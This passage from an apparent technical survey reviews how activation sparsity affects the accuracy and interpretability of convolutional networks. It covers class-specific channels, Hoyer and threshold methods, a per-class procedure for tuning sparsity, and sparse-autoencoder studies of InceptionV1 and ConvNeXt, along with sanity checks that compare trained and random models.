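Guo and colleagues tested this on a ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10. With all channels, the PICNN network's accuracy was 95.1%, compared with 95.2% for an ordinary network. With only the cluster for the relevant class, it was 94.8%, compared with 58.8% for random clusters in the ordinary network. The 94.8% may overstate how well the method works, because the remaining channels partly indicate which class the network chose the first time. Removing only the relevant cluster is a better test, and it lowered the PICNN network's accuracy to 33.3%, while the ordinary network's hardly changed (95.0%). On the six Pascal animals, though, the PICNN network still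 got 63.9% right without the relevant cluster, so the other channels contained a lot of information about the class.

The separation reduced accuracy more as the number of classes grew. Accuracy fell from 75.5% to 72.4% with 100 classes, and from 61.9% to 55.5% with 200. Many classes share parts, such as wheels or fur, and a channel reserved for one class can't easily serve the others.

PICNN does not make the layer sparse for a given image, because at inference the network classifies from all its channels, and any number of them may be active. Guo and colleagues aim to match channels to classes rather than to patterns, so a channel in the cat cluster may respond to ears, whiskers and sofas.

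### One part of an object, in one place

*Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wu and Zhu, 2018) introduces a loss that comes closer to making each filter detect a single pattern. It pushes each filter in a late layer to respond to only one class, and to one small region in each image of that class. Zhang and colleagues assume that a shape repeated across an object is probably a texture and that one occurring only once is probably a part, such as a head.

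The loss compares a filter's n × n feature map x with a set of templates. For every position μ there is a positive template that peaks there:

T_μ[i, j] = τ · max(1 − β · d/n, −1)

Here d is the number of horizontal and vertical steps from (i, j) to μ, τ is a small positive constant, and β = 4. One more template, T⁻, equals −τ everywhere and stands for "this filter should be silent". The probability of a map given a template grows with their overlap:

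p(x | T) = exp(Σ_ij x_ij · T[i, j]) / Z_T

where Z_T is the sum of the same exponential over the training maps. The loss for the filter is the negative mutual information between maps and templates:

loss_f = − Σ_T p(T) · Σ_x p(x | T) · log( p(x | T) / p(x) )

Mutual information is high when it is clear which template a map matches. Zhang and colleagues show that, apart from a constant, the loss is the sum of the uncertainty about whether the image belongs to the filter's class and the uncertainty about where in the image the filter's region lies. A filter's class is the one whose images activate it most. On images of that class, training pushes the map towards the template centred on its strongest cell, and on all other images it suppresses the map's activations.

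A mask enforces the same idea in the forward pass. The network finds the map's strongest cell, multiplies the map by the template centred there, and sets negative results to zero. In a 14 × 14 map, the template is positive only within three steps of its centre, so at most 25 of the 196 cells can stay nonzero. The mask therefore guarantees spatial sparsity, whereas the loss only encourages the channel to stay inactive on other classes.

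To test the filters, Zhang and colleagues used photographs of animals on which people had marked heads, legs and other parts. A filter matched a part in an image if the region where it responded most strongly overlapped the part by more than a fifth of the total area the two covered. For networks that recognise one kind of animal, the average rate at which filters matched their best part rose from 0.495 to 0.770 for VGG-16 and from 0.257 to 0.390 for VGG-S, a smaller network. But they measured this after applying the mask, which trims each region to a compact patch, so some of the gain may come from the mask and not from better filters.

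Their second measure avoids that problem, because the mask doesn't move a map's own strongest cell. It records how much the distance between that cell and a landmark such as the head varies from image to image, as a fraction of the image's diagonal. For VGG-16 and 30 kinds of animal, the variation fell from 0.144 to 0.085. The filters therefore respond at similar places on the body more consistently, although the loss doesn't directly require this. A filter that responded to the head in one photograph and a leg in the next would fit one of the templates each time, and so would satisfy the loss as well as a consistent filter.

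The method still allows several filters to respond to the same part, and Zhang and colleagues found that the top layer mostly encoded heads. Each filter is also assigned to one class, so a tree filter shared between road scenes, as in Elite BackProp, would count as a failure. The method suits objects with distinct parts better than lesions or textures that occur in many places at once. Zhang and colleagues left out residual networks because their shortcut connections mix the patterns of different filters in one feature map.

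The effect on accuracy depended on the task. When the task was to recognise a single kind of animal, VGG-16's accuracy fell from 98.7% to 95.4% on the Pascal photographs and from 98.9% to 96.5% on birds. When the task was to tell six Pascal animals apart, its accuracy rose from 89.7% to 91.6%, and VGG-S's rose from 78.2% to 86.1%. Zhang and colleagues added a convolutional layer to the interpretable networks, which may explain part of that rise.

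## What sparsity costs in accuracy and how to set its strength

Some of the sparse networks covered so far lost accuracy, while others matched or beat their unconstrained counterparts. Kasioumis and colleagues claim that their method does not reduce accuracy, and Rudin argues that interpretable models in general don't have to be less accurate. For sparse activations, the evidence supports these claims at moderate sparsity, but not at the very low densities that leave few enough active units in a layer for a person to read.

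### The zeros in an ordinary network

If the values entering a ReLU were random and centred on zero, about half of its outputs would be zero. In *Inducing and Exploiting Activation Sparsity for Fast Neural Network Inference*, Kurtz, Kopinsky and colleagues (2020) found averages close to this in ordinary ImageNet classifiers, with 53% of activations at zero in ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 and 48% in MobileNet, a small network for phones. Deeper and wider networks had a higher share of zeros, up to 63% in a ResNet-101 with twice the usual number of channels. The share tended to be below half in layers near the input and above half in later layers.

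*Bug or Feature²* (Shvetsov, Serkov and colleagues, 2026) traces many of these zeros to the first steps of training. Before training, a network's output is essentially random, and every active unit tends to make it larger. Lowering a unit's value therefore reduces the error on average, so gradient descent lowers the weights that feed it, and more values fall below zero. Shvetsov and colleagues proved this for untrained ReLU networks under two common losses and observed the same drift with random inputs and random targets. In most of their networks, 60% to 80% of the values entering the activation function were negative. The exception was a ResNet with batch normalisation, which recentres the values at every step. This fits the figures near 50% that Kurtz and colleagues found for ResNets.

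### Adding zeros at little cost

Kurtz and colleagues wanted faster networks, not more readable ones, and combined two tools to get more zeros. The first is a penalty on each layer's activations v:

H(v) = (Σ_i |v_i|)² / Σ_i v_i²

The penalty (Σ|v|)² / Σv² is the square of the ratio inside the Hoyer measure. It equals 1 when one activation is non-zero and n when all n are equal. Multiplying every activation by the same constant leaves it unchanged, so a network can't reduce the penalty by shrinking everything. For non-negative activations, gradient descent on the penalty lowers values below Σv² / Σv and raises values above it. With activations of 3, 1 and 0.1, this threshold is 10.01 / 4.1, or about 2.4, so the 3 grows while the other two shrink. An L1 penalty would push all three down equally hard.

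The second tool is a ReLU with a threshold T, called FATReLU:

FATReLU(x) = x if x ≥ T, and 0 otherwise

A value just above T passes at full size, whereas a Sparling layer passes only the excess. This jump makes FATReLU awkward to train from scratch, so Kurtz and colleagues apply it to a trained network:

1. Train the network further with the Hoyer penalty.
2. For each layer separately, search for the highest threshold that costs no more than a small tolerance in accuracy, at first 0.2%.
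3. Use all these thresholds together and train for one more epoch.
4. Repeat with a higher tolerance if the network recovers its accuracy and a lower one if it doesn't.

The table gives the average sparsity of each network. Accuracy stayed within 0.3% of the original in every case.

| | No constraint | L1 | Hoyer | Hoyer and thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 48% | 52% | 58% | 60% |
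| ResNet-18 | 53% | 55% | 62% | 67% |
| ResNet-50 | 53% | 54% | 61% | 65% |
| ResNet-101 | 57% | – | – | 79% |
| ResNet-50, double width | 58% | – | – | 81% |
| ResNet-101, double width | 63% | – | – | 84% |

The comparison with L1 may favour the Hoyer penalty somewhat, because Kurtz and colleagues tuned it themselves but took the L1 settings from earlier work. *Towards the Connection between Activation Sparsity and Flat Minima* (2026) notes that the method of Kurtz and colleagues depends on carefully designed procedures for choosing the thresholds.

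The large gains in the wide networks suggest that many activations are redundant. Kurtz and colleagues found more direct evidence when they gave each channel of ResNet-18 its own threshold. About 10% of the channels had so little effect that the network did not need them. But about 30% could not tolerate a higher threshold than the layer already had, and tuning each channel separately raised sparsity by only about two percentage points.

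These experiments show that an ordinary network can lose many of its activations with almost no drop in accuracy, but far too many remain for a person to read. Even at 84% sparsity, a layer the size of VGG-16's last convolutional layer would have about 16,000 active values.

### Where accuracy collapses

Removing weights from a network usually lowers accuracy gradually. For activations, Kurtz and colleagues found a sharp limit on how sparse each layer could be made. Retraining restored full accuracy below that limit, but even long retraining failed to do so above it.

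The 2026 experiments by Shvetsov and colleagues show a similar pattern. They set the sparsity of four kinds of network, including a ResNet-18 and a small language model, and expressed each result as a share of the best one for that kind of network. A curve fitted to 79 results gives

performance = 0.978 − 0.635 · s^16.72

where s is the sparsity. By this curve, the loss is 0.2 percentage points at 70% sparsity, 1.5 at 80%, 11 at 90% and 27 at 95%. Shvetsov and colleagues place the start of the decline at about 70%. Shortcut connections made networks more robust to sparsity. A much smaller example comes from *Hardware Efficient Approximate Convolution with Tunable Error Tolerance for CNNs* (2026), which tests increasing thresholds for skipping multiplications in LeNet-5, an early digit classifier. Accuracy stayed between 97.4% and 97.9% at five settings, then fell to 90.7% at the sixth.

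Sparling's layer works at 99.995% sparsity on DigitCircle, so 70% is not a general limit. Sparling constrains only one layer, whereas these experiments made layers throughout the network sparse, so the losses could accumulate. A ring of digits also needs only a few active values to represent it. Neither result predicts where accuracy will collapse in a photograph classifier with a single sparse layer.

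Accuracy depends on the positions of the active values as well as their number. In *Sparsely Activated Networks*, Bizopoulos and Koutsouris (2019) trained small networks with two filters to rebuild images from sparse feature maps, then trained a simple classifier on the rebuilt images. One version kept the k largest activations anywhere in the map, and another kept the largest in each cell of a grid. With the largest filters, both versions reduced the description of an image to 12–14% of its original size. On handwritten digits, accuracy fell by 8.8 percentage points with the first version and 1.7 with the second. On pictures of clothing, it fell by 19.6 and 4.3 points. The k largest activations tend to cluster around the same few peaks, leaving other parts of the image with no active values.

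### Why a strong constraint hurts and a mild one may help

A sparse layer can reduce accuracy by discarding weak evidence, like the blurred 7 in the DigitCircle task, before later layers can combine it with other signs. Many weak signs spread over an image may all disappear, although together they would have identified the class. The severe cases that the sparse BagNet missed may be an example. A sparse layer also passes on less information in total, but this is seldom the problem. Even at its minimum density, a Sparling layer could carry up to six times the information that a DigitCircle answer needs.

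Sparsity also makes training harder. Inactive units receive no gradient, so the units that happen to be active early keep an advantage, as with k-WTA.

Early training is also a poor time to assign channels to classes. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that in early and middle layers, units that respond selectively to one class become common in the first few epochs and then decline. Switching them off did much more damage during that phase than later. A class-wise penalty applied from the first epoch could therefore make this temporary selectivity permanent.

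A mild sparsity constraint may improve accuracy. Kurtz and colleagues often saw a small gain at low thresholds, which they suggest comes from removing noise. The constraint may also act as a regulariser, making it harder for the network to memorise details of the training images.

*Joint Training Across Multiple Activation Sparsity Regimes* (Wang, 2026) tested this idea on CIFAR-10 with a wide ResNet. Each layer could keep all its activations at first, then a smaller share with every epoch. When training accuracy dropped too far, the limit returned to 100% and the cycle began again. The best test accuracy rose from 86.9% to 88.0%. But each figure comes from a single run without data augmentation, and augmentation (random shifts and flips of the training images) might have given the same benefit. The best results also came after the limit had returned to a fairly high level, so the most accurate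 network was not very sparse, though temporary sparsity may have helped training.

### Raising and lowering class selectivity

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested a related property, the extent to which a channel responds to one class more than to others. They average a channel's activations over positions and then over the images of each class. Its class selectivity is

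SI = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the average for the class with the strongest response and μ_rest the average for all other classes. (A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) A channel that responds equally to all classes scores 0, and one that responds to a single class scores 1.

Earlier studies had mostly switched off selective units in trained networks. That shows whether a finished network relies on such units, but not whether it needed to learn them. Leavitt and Morcos therefore changed selectivity during training by using the loss

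loss = cross-entropy − α · (average SI)

A positive α rewards selectivity, and a negative α penalizes it. They trained 20 networks with different random seeds at each setting.

In a ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, lowering average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. At 0.12, accuracy was back to its original level. In a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, selectivity could be cut by 60% without reducing accuracy, and by about 95% with a loss of two percentage points. In VGG-16, a tenfold reduction in selectivity lowered accuracy by about one point.

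Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in all three networks, even at the smallest α tested. The ResNet-18's accuracy eventually fell to about 25%. Its accuracy was six percentage points lower at α = 2 than at α = −2. Applying the term only to the first three or last three layers gave similar results.

This is evidence against forcing channels to specialise in classes, but it is weaker evidence about sparsity, because a channel's class selectivity doesn't determine how often it is active. A channel that averages 1 on cats and 0.25 on other animals has a selectivity of 0.6, yet it may be active on every image. A channel that detects a rare texture has a selectivity of 0 if the texture is equally common in all classes, even though it may be active on only one image in a hundred.

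Leavitt and Morcos checked whether sparsity could explain their results. In the ResNet-20, accuracy had already fallen by 5% at a setting where most units still responded to more than 80% of images. Dead units didn't explain the loss either. With a leaky ReLU, which lets a fraction of each negative value through, no units died, but accuracy still collapsed.

Their results therefore apply most directly to methods that reserve channels for single classes. They suggest that a penalty should favour channels for patterns, which several classes can share, over channels for classes. They don't show that every method with single-class channels must lose accuracy, since the clusters of Guo and colleagues reduced accuracy very little with ten classes.

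### Sparsity and overfitting

A network overfits when it keeps improving on its training images while getting worse on new ones. In *The Impact of Activation Sparsity on Overfitting in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Huesmann, Garcia Rodriguez and colleagues (2021) found that sparser activations were associated with more overfitting, the opposite of what we would expect if sparsity always acted as a regulariser. When they trained a small network on CIFAR-100, their measure of sparsity jumped in the second convolutional layer just before the test loss began to rise after the fourth epoch. VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a third large network showed a similar pattern.

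Adding a penalty against sparsity raised the small network's best accuracy from 38.5% to 51.2%. Batch normalisation, an ordinary technique, gave most of the same gain, reaching 49.5%, while dropout reached only 40.3%.

Their measure does not count zeros. At each position, it applies softmax to the D channel values before the ReLU and calculates

sparsity = 1 − e^H / D

where H is the entropy of the resulting shares and e^H is roughly the number of channels that hold a substantial share. The result depends on the scale of the values. Two channels with values of 1 and 2 have a sparsity of about 0.1, but with values of 10 and 20 it is 0.5, the maximum for two channels, although all the values are positive in both cases. The rise before overfitting may therefore partly reflect growing activations. The penalty may have helped by keeping them small, as batch normalisation also does.

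*Impact of Batch Normalization on Convolutional Network Representations* (2025) describes a similar result from earlier work by Pretorius and colleagues, in which fully connected networks with batch normalisation had less sparse activations and tended to do better on new data. Sparse activations clearly don't guarantee against overfitting, though these results don't show that a deliberate sparsity constraint causes it.

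### A procedure for choosing the strength

Current practice resembles what Kurtz and colleagues did. According to the survey *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (2025), engineers raise each layer's threshold in steps, training briefly after each one, as far as they can while keeping the loss of accuracy within a small limit. A limit on overall accuracy may be enough when the aim is speed. If people will use the network's explanations, a limit for each class is safer, because the network can fail on a rare class with little effect on overall accuracy.

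1. Train the unconstrained network with several random seeds. Give it the same data, augmentation and number of epochs as the sparse networks will get, and record its accuracy for each class.
2. Set the lowest acceptable accuracy for each class before looking at any sparse results. Check that there are enough validation images to measure it. With 50 images of a class and an accuracy near 80%, the standard error is almost 6 percentage points, and with 1,000 images it is about 1.3.
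3. Sweep the penalty or the target density in constant ratios, for example by halving the density each time. Start each run from a denser network and tighten the constraint gradually.
4. Measure the density that results. A penalty weight doesn't determine it, and even a top-k limit only caps it, because the ReLU may already have removed more. Wang warns that mixing up the two overstates the effect of the constraint.
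5. Repeat each setting with several seeds, and plot accuracy against density for every class, with density on a logarithmic scale. Show each run separately, since an average can hide one that collapsed.
6. Take the sparsest setting at which every class stays above its limit in all runs. If accuracy collapses at the next setting, choose a slightly denser one.
7. Compare the errors of the sparse and dense networks in the classes that lost most, and look at the images that only the sparse network gets wrong.
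8. Measure the chosen network once on test images that played no part in these choices.

The following made-up results show why the limits should apply to each class. Accuracy must stay above 93% on the common class, which makes up 90% of the images, and above 80% on the rare class.

| Density | Common class | Rare class | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 96% | 86% | 95.0% |
| 10% | 96% | 84% | 94.8% |
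| 2% | 96% | 81% | 94.5% |
| 0.5% | 95% | 62% | 91.7% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 30% | 84.0% |

The procedure selects a density of 2%. If the only requirement were an overall accuracy of 90%, the choice would be 0.5%, and the network would miss 38% of the rare cases.

The images in step 7 often suggest a remedy. If the sparse network misses large, diffuse findings, an L2 penalty may suit the task better than L1. If it confuses two small patterns, it may need more channels.

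### Warning signs during training

If the sparsity constraint is too strong at the start, the training loss stays near the level of random guessing. For ten equally common classes, that is a cross-entropy of ln 10, or about 2.3. Training longer rarely helps, so the solution, as with Sparling, is to start with a denser layer.

Dead channels are harder to notice. In *Fundamental Limits of Neural Network Sparsification*, Roy, Misra and Singh (2026) trained sparse autoencoders with 8,192 units on synthetic images and gradually reduced the number of active units from 500 to 50. The share of dead units rose from 1.2% to 34% on simple shapes and from 4.8% to 63% on coloured scenes. An L1 penalty left 42% of units dead on the shapes and 91% on the scenes. Another 100 epochs of training with 50 active units changed the shares by at most three percentage points. The autoencoders still rebuilt the images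 about as well as before, so the usual measure of quality did not reveal the dead units.

These autoencoders had thousands of units for images that vary in only five or six ways, so a classifier may well have a smaller share of dead channels. But when many channels die, the rest are more likely to be polysemantic. So it is worth counting, after every epoch, how many channels were active on at least one image. The count should cover the whole training set, because a channel for a rare pattern can look dead on a small sample.

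An L1 penalty can also shrink activations without making them zero. If a layer's weights and biases halve while the next layer's weights double, the network's output stays the same, because ReLU(x/2) = ReLU(x)/2. The penalty halves, but no more activations are zero than before. When this happens during training, the penalty keeps falling while the density stays flat. Limiting the next layer's weights, as Kasioumis and colleagues recommend, makes this less likely. The Hoyer penalty doesn't encourage it, because shrinking all the activations equally leaves that penalty unchanged. Counting only activations above a fixed cut-off hides the problem, because the shrunken values fall below the cut-off and get counted as zeros.

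## Looking for sparse features inside an ordinary network

A classifier trained without a sparsity constraint may still have a sparse description. The simplest way to look for one is to count the activations that are zero. About half the activations in a ReLU layer are zero, and individual channels can be much sparser. *Curve Detectors*, an article on the classifier InceptionV1, reports that the channels that detect curves in one layer fire at only 10% of positions, although the network was not trained for sparsity.

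But counting zeros can miss features in superposition, because each is a direction across several channels. If a network represents fur by a combination of forty channels, one patch of fur activates all forty, and the count is the same as for forty separate patterns that each activate one channel.

### Three features in two channels

Suppose a layer has two channels, A and B, whose values can be negative, as they often are before a ReLU. Three patterns share these channels. At strength 1, a wheel adds (1, 0) to the pair, a leaf adds (0, 1), and fur adds (−0.6, −0.8). One can read each pattern by measuring how far the pair points in its direction and setting negative results to zero:

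wheel = ReLU(A)

leaf = ReLU(B)

fur = ReLU(−0.6 · A − 0.8 · B)

| Patterns present, each at strength 5 | A | B | Wheel | Leaf | Fur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Leaf | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Fur | −3 | −4 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Wheel and leaf | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Wheel and fur | 2 | −4 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Fur makes both channels non-zero but makes only one of the three readings non-zero. In the last row, the non-zero readings are for the right patterns, but they are less than half the true strengths because wheel and fur partly cancel in channel A. Adding the patterns together at those strengths gives (0.8, −1.6) instead of (2, −4). The readings are therefore reliable only if wheels and fur rarely occur at the same position.

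The example also shows how easily sparsity can come from the method rather than the data. Any pair of values, including random noise, is an exact sum of at most two of these three directions with positive strengths, so a code with at least one zero always exists, whether or not the data contain three patterns. It would be better evidence for three patterns if a single direction were usually enough.

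### Training a sparse autoencoder on a CNN

Nobody knows the feature directions in a real layer in advance, so a sparse autoencoder has to learn them from the activations. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained such autoencoders on five early layers of InceptionV1. Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one on ConvNeXt-Tiny, a more recent CNN, after fine-tuning the network to recognise 70 families of aircraft. The procedure has six steps.

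1. Freeze the classifier and choose a layer. At each position, collect the values of all channels as one vector x. The last stage of ConvNeXt-Tiny outputs 7 × 7 × 768 values, so each image gives 49 vectors of 768 numbers.
2. Subtract the average vector, so that the autoencoder doesn't need features for what all positions have in common.
3. Encode each vector as a longer list of feature activations, z = ReLU(W_enc · x + b_enc), and decode it again, x̂ = W_dec · z + b_dec. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature.
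4. Train both parts to minimise the loss below.
5. For each feature, look at the image patches where it is most active, and at others where it is weakly active.
6. Change the feature's activation, decode, and run the rest of the classifier to see how its output changes.

The basic loss is

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σ_j |z_j|

averaged over the vectors. The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is an L1 penalty on the feature activations. As in a classifier, the autoencoder can evade the penalty by halving z and doubling the columns of W_dec. One remedy is to keep every column at length 1. Gorton instead scaled each feature's activation by the length of its column.

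Researchers usually report reconstruction quality as explained variance. To calculate it, they divide the reconstruction's squared error by the squared error of always guessing the average vector, then subtract the result from 1. A value of 1 means perfect reconstruction.

Large areas of background produce only small activations. Gorton therefore sampled ten positions from each image, favouring those with large activations. This saves computation, but the autoencoder learns less about weak activations, which may also matter to the classifier.

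The designer has to choose how many features there are and how many may be active at once. A small set of features forces unrelated patterns to share one, while a large set may split one pattern among several. Gorton used twice as many features as channels in the first layer, four times as many in the next two and eight times as many in the last two. Sharma used 8,192 features for 768 channels.

An L1 penalty shrinks the activations that remain and can leave features dead. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore set the density directly by keeping only the k largest feature activations for each input, as in k-WTA. Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026), in *Beyond the Hard Budget*, tested different values of k on image embeddings from transformers. On one classifier, raising k from 32 to 128 of 8,192 features improved reconstruction,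 increasing explained variance from 0.776 to 0.839. It also made the features less readable, as judged by a monosemanticity score that measures how alike the images that activate a feature are, which fell from 0.346 to 0.155.

Jacquier and colleagues then penalised the activations that the top-k rule would discard. At k = 32, this raised the score from 0.346 to 0.474 without worsening the reconstruction.

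### Curve detectors that no channel shows

Earlier researchers had found a family of channels in InceptionV1 that respond to curves. Each responds most strongly to one orientation, and some orientations in between had no channel of their own. Gorton tested the autoencoder's features on artificial curves of many orientations and radii. Some features closely matched the known channels, and others responded to the missing orientations, which the network had been representing with combinations of channels.

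Another channel responded to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder split it into three main features, one for each curve and a third for both. Gorton suspected that the third was the autoencoder's mistake and trained two more autoencoders with stronger L1 penalties. As the penalty increased, the double-curve feature weakened and the two single-curve features grew, as one would expect if the channel mixed two patterns. But the result also shows that the features depend on the strength of the penalty, and a stronger penalty itself favours a description with fewer active features.

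Similarly, a channel for boundaries with fur on one side split into a general boundary feature and a fur-specific one. Gorton presents these as examples and does not systematically test how typical they are. The curve features are the most convincing because they complete a series that other researchers had already described and tested.

InceptionV1 divides its layers into parallel branches with filters of different sizes. Gorton first trained autoencoders on only one branch of each of the two branched layers, assuming that each feature would stay within one branch. A later autoencoder trained on all branches showed many features spread across them, and even the most concentrated feature had only about 80% of its positive weight on the branch with 5 × 5 filters. The original features remain valid, but training on one branch missed others. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using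 k sparse autoencoders* (2025) adds examples of features that extend across layers.

### Aircraft parts and the effect of removing them

Sharma inspected the 50 patches that most strongly activated each feature and chose eight features that looked meaningful, such as landing gear, passenger windows and the struts between a biplane's wings. None matched a single concept exactly. For example, a landing-gear feature also responded to engines, and all of its top 50 patches came from Boeing 737s.

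To test whether the classifier used these features, Sharma altered the images and, separately, the features. The table shows the average drop in the correct class's logit (its score before conversion to a probability) and the share of predictions that changed.

| Change | Fall in logit | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Blur the feature's strongest patch | 0.478 | 1.5% |
| Blur a random patch | 0.080 | 0.5% |
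| Blur 3 × 3 patches around the strongest | 4.503 | 22.0% |
| Blur 3 × 3 random patches | 1.074 | 4.5% |
| Set the feature to zero at its strongest position | 0.007 | 0% |
| Set the feature to zero at all positions | 0.098 | 0% |

The features indicate positions that matter, but removing one feature hardly changes the classifier's output. Sharma concludes that the evidence is distributed over many features and positions. The effect at one position is very small partly because the classifier averages 49 positions before producing its output.

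The controls are weaker than the table suggests. A random patch is more likely than a feature's strongest patch to show sky or runway, so blurring other parts of the aircraft would be a fairer comparison. Sharma also set random features to zero and found almost no effect, but most of the 8,192 features were probably already inactive at those positions.

Much of a feature's activation depended on pixels outside its strongest patch, which is the patch a reader would look at. Blurring that patch alone lowered the activation by 0.310 on average, whereas blurring the surrounding patches as well lowered it by 1.578.

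The autoencoder had an explained variance of 0.9978, but Sharma does not report how many features were active at each position. The study therefore shows that an autoencoder can find recognisable features, but not that a few of them are enough to describe a position.

### Seeing what a feature changes

The strongest patches can leave a feature's meaning open even when they all look alike. If a bird's spots always appear where its plumage is brown, the patches don't show whether the feature responds to the spots or to the colour. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, address this by changing a feature and turning the result back into an image. For an activation vector h, a feature k with activation z_k and direction w_k, they compute

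h′ = h + (γ − 1) · z_k · w_k

Setting γ = 0 removes the feature's contribution, γ = 1 changes nothing, and larger values strengthen the feature. They add only the change to the original vector, so the autoencoder's reconstruction error doesn't affect the result. They apply the change to the patches that account for at least 80% of the feature's total activation. A separately trained decoder then draws the image, and a person can compare the versions.

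Gu and colleagues tested whether these images help explain features of two vision transformers, DINOv3 and SigLIP 2. For each of 1,000 features per dataset, they gave a language model an explanation of the feature and had it choose which of two new photographs activated the feature more. Guessing would be right half the time. The accuracies for DINOv3 on bird photographs were as follows.

| Explanation shown | Accuracy |
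|---|---|
| Written description | 62.8% |
| Strongly activating images | 66.3% |
| Strongly activating images and interventions | 68.2% |
| Strongly and weakly activating images | 73.0% |
| All three kinds of image | 74.8% |

The interventions helped, but adding weakly activating images helped more and needs no image decoder. On ImageNet with DINOv3, though, adding interventions to strongly activating images alone lowered the accuracy from 74.7% to 71.4%. The judge was also a language model, so the test doesn't show how much people would gain. The formula also works for a CNN, but it requires training a decoder for the CNN's activations. That decoder may draw details that usually accompany a pattern but that the feature doesn't represent.

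### Splitting one channel without changing the network

In *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025) split single channels exactly, whereas sparse autoencoders replace a whole layer with an approximation. In a ResNet-50, one channel in the penultimate layer mattered for both "digital clock" and "cauliflower". To find out whether it detected one shared pattern or two different ones, they measured how much each channel in the previous layer contributed to it for each class. The two lists of contributions had a cosine similarity of 0.47, where 1 would mean the same proportions. They treat a channel as polysemantic when the similarity is below 0.5.

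They then replace the channel c with three:

- c₁ keeps all incoming connections except those that serve mainly the cauliflower.
- c₂ keeps all except those that serve mainly the clock.
- c₃ keeps only the connections that serve neither in particular.

The connections in c₃ occur in both c₁ and c₂, so subtracting c₃ once restores the original channel:

c = c₁ + c₂ − c₃

The rest of the network receives the same values as before, so its output doesn't change. Hesse and colleagues applied this to every channel in the layer that met their definition. On images of the first class, c₁ averaged 114% of the original activation and c₂ averaged −9%. On images of the second class, they averaged −21% and 125%. c₃ was close to zero in both cases.

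The split works well for channels that combine two patterns belonging to different classes. It can't find a pattern spread over many channels or separate two patterns within one class. The result also depends on the cut-off, and the clock and cauliflower channel is only just below it. Different incoming connections also don't prove that a person would see two patterns.

### One cluster at each position

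Clustering gives an even sparser description. In *Post-hoc Self-Explanation of CNNs*, Boubekki and Clemmensen (2026) cluster the vectors in a trained ResNet34 using k-means, which groups similar vectors around an average called a prototype. They find five or ten prototypes for each class, assign every position in an image to its closest prototype, and predict the class whose prototypes occur most often. This turns the image into a map of labelled regions, with example patches from the training images for each label.

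The table compares the test accuracy of the original network, an earlier k-means method that clusters whole images after average pooling, and two versions that cluster positions.

| | Handwritten digits | STL10 (10 classes) | CUB-200 (200 bird species) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 99.4% | 86.1% | 79.1% |
| k-means on whole images | 99.4% | 85.6% | 78.6% |
| k-means on positions, last block | 99.4% | 85.5% | 75.2% |
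| k-means on positions, last three blocks | 98.5% | 77.9% | 52.8% |

Using the last three blocks lowers performance on birds by 26 percentage points, though Boubekki and Clemmensen describe the loss as slight. Using only the last block lowers it by about four points. The three-block version gives the most detailed maps, but that detail comes with a large loss in performance when classes look alike.

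K-means doesn't alter the original network, so its accuracy is unchanged. But the prototypes explain the new classifier's predictions, not the original network's. On birds, the accuracies of the two models differ by 3.9 percentage points with the last block and 26.3 with the last three, so the models must disagree on at least that share of test images. Each position also gets only one label, even where two patterns overlap.

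### Whether the sparsity was there before

K-means assigns each position to exactly one cluster by construction, and a top-k autoencoder activates k features per input, so neither number describes the network. An L1 penalty also produces zeros by design. Even if the sparsity is real, it may come from the images rather than from anything the classifier learned.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this on language models in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained autoencoders on Pythia, a family of models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. A language model described each feature from text that activated it, then used the description to judge which marked words in other text activated the feature. In many settings, these interpretability scores were about as high for the random copies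 as for the trained models. The scores fell nearly to chance when a trained model received random noise in place of words, so the test could detect a lack of structure.

Algebra explains part of this. Suppose an input x is a sum of a few patterns out of many, x = D · s, where s is sparse. Multiplying by any weight matrix W gives W · x = (W · D) · s. This changes the patterns' directions but not which ones are active. A random layer can therefore pass on sparse structure that was already in its input. In small experiments with ReLU networks, Heap and colleagues found signs that random layers may also add to that structure.

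The features did differ in what they represented. In the random models, they mostly responded to one word or a few, while in the later layers of the trained models they responded to a wider range of words, which suggests more abstract meanings. Heap and colleagues conclude that average scores can't establish that autoencoders succeed on trained models, but they don't claim that autoencoders fail. They also cite contrary results from other studies. In one-layer transformers, scores clearly differed between trained and random models, and in a study on board games, autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in the trained networks.

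Photographs have sparse structure of their own, such as edges, so the same objection applies to CNNs. Neither Gorton nor Sharma tested for this by training an autoencoder on an untrained copy of the classifier. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) comes closest to that test, though it used no sparse autoencoders. It compared trained image networks with untrained versions of 79 architectures and found that the untrained networks shared some structure with one another, but that this structure differed strongly from what the trained networks had in common.

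### Random dictionaries, seeds and reconstruction error

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a trained language model but randomized parts of the autoencoder. In one version, each feature's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. This autoencoder explained 0.79 of the variance, compared with 0.85 for a fully trained one, and its interpretability score was 0.88, compared with 0.90. It also did about as well as the fully trained one when they edited features to change facts in the model's answers.

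That version is not fully random, since a direction may turn by up to 37 degrees. With completely fixed random directions, explained variance fell to 0.58. Learning clearly improved the reconstruction, but most of the usual scores hardly changed. Korznikov and colleagues describe their result as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not a rejection of autoencoders themselves.

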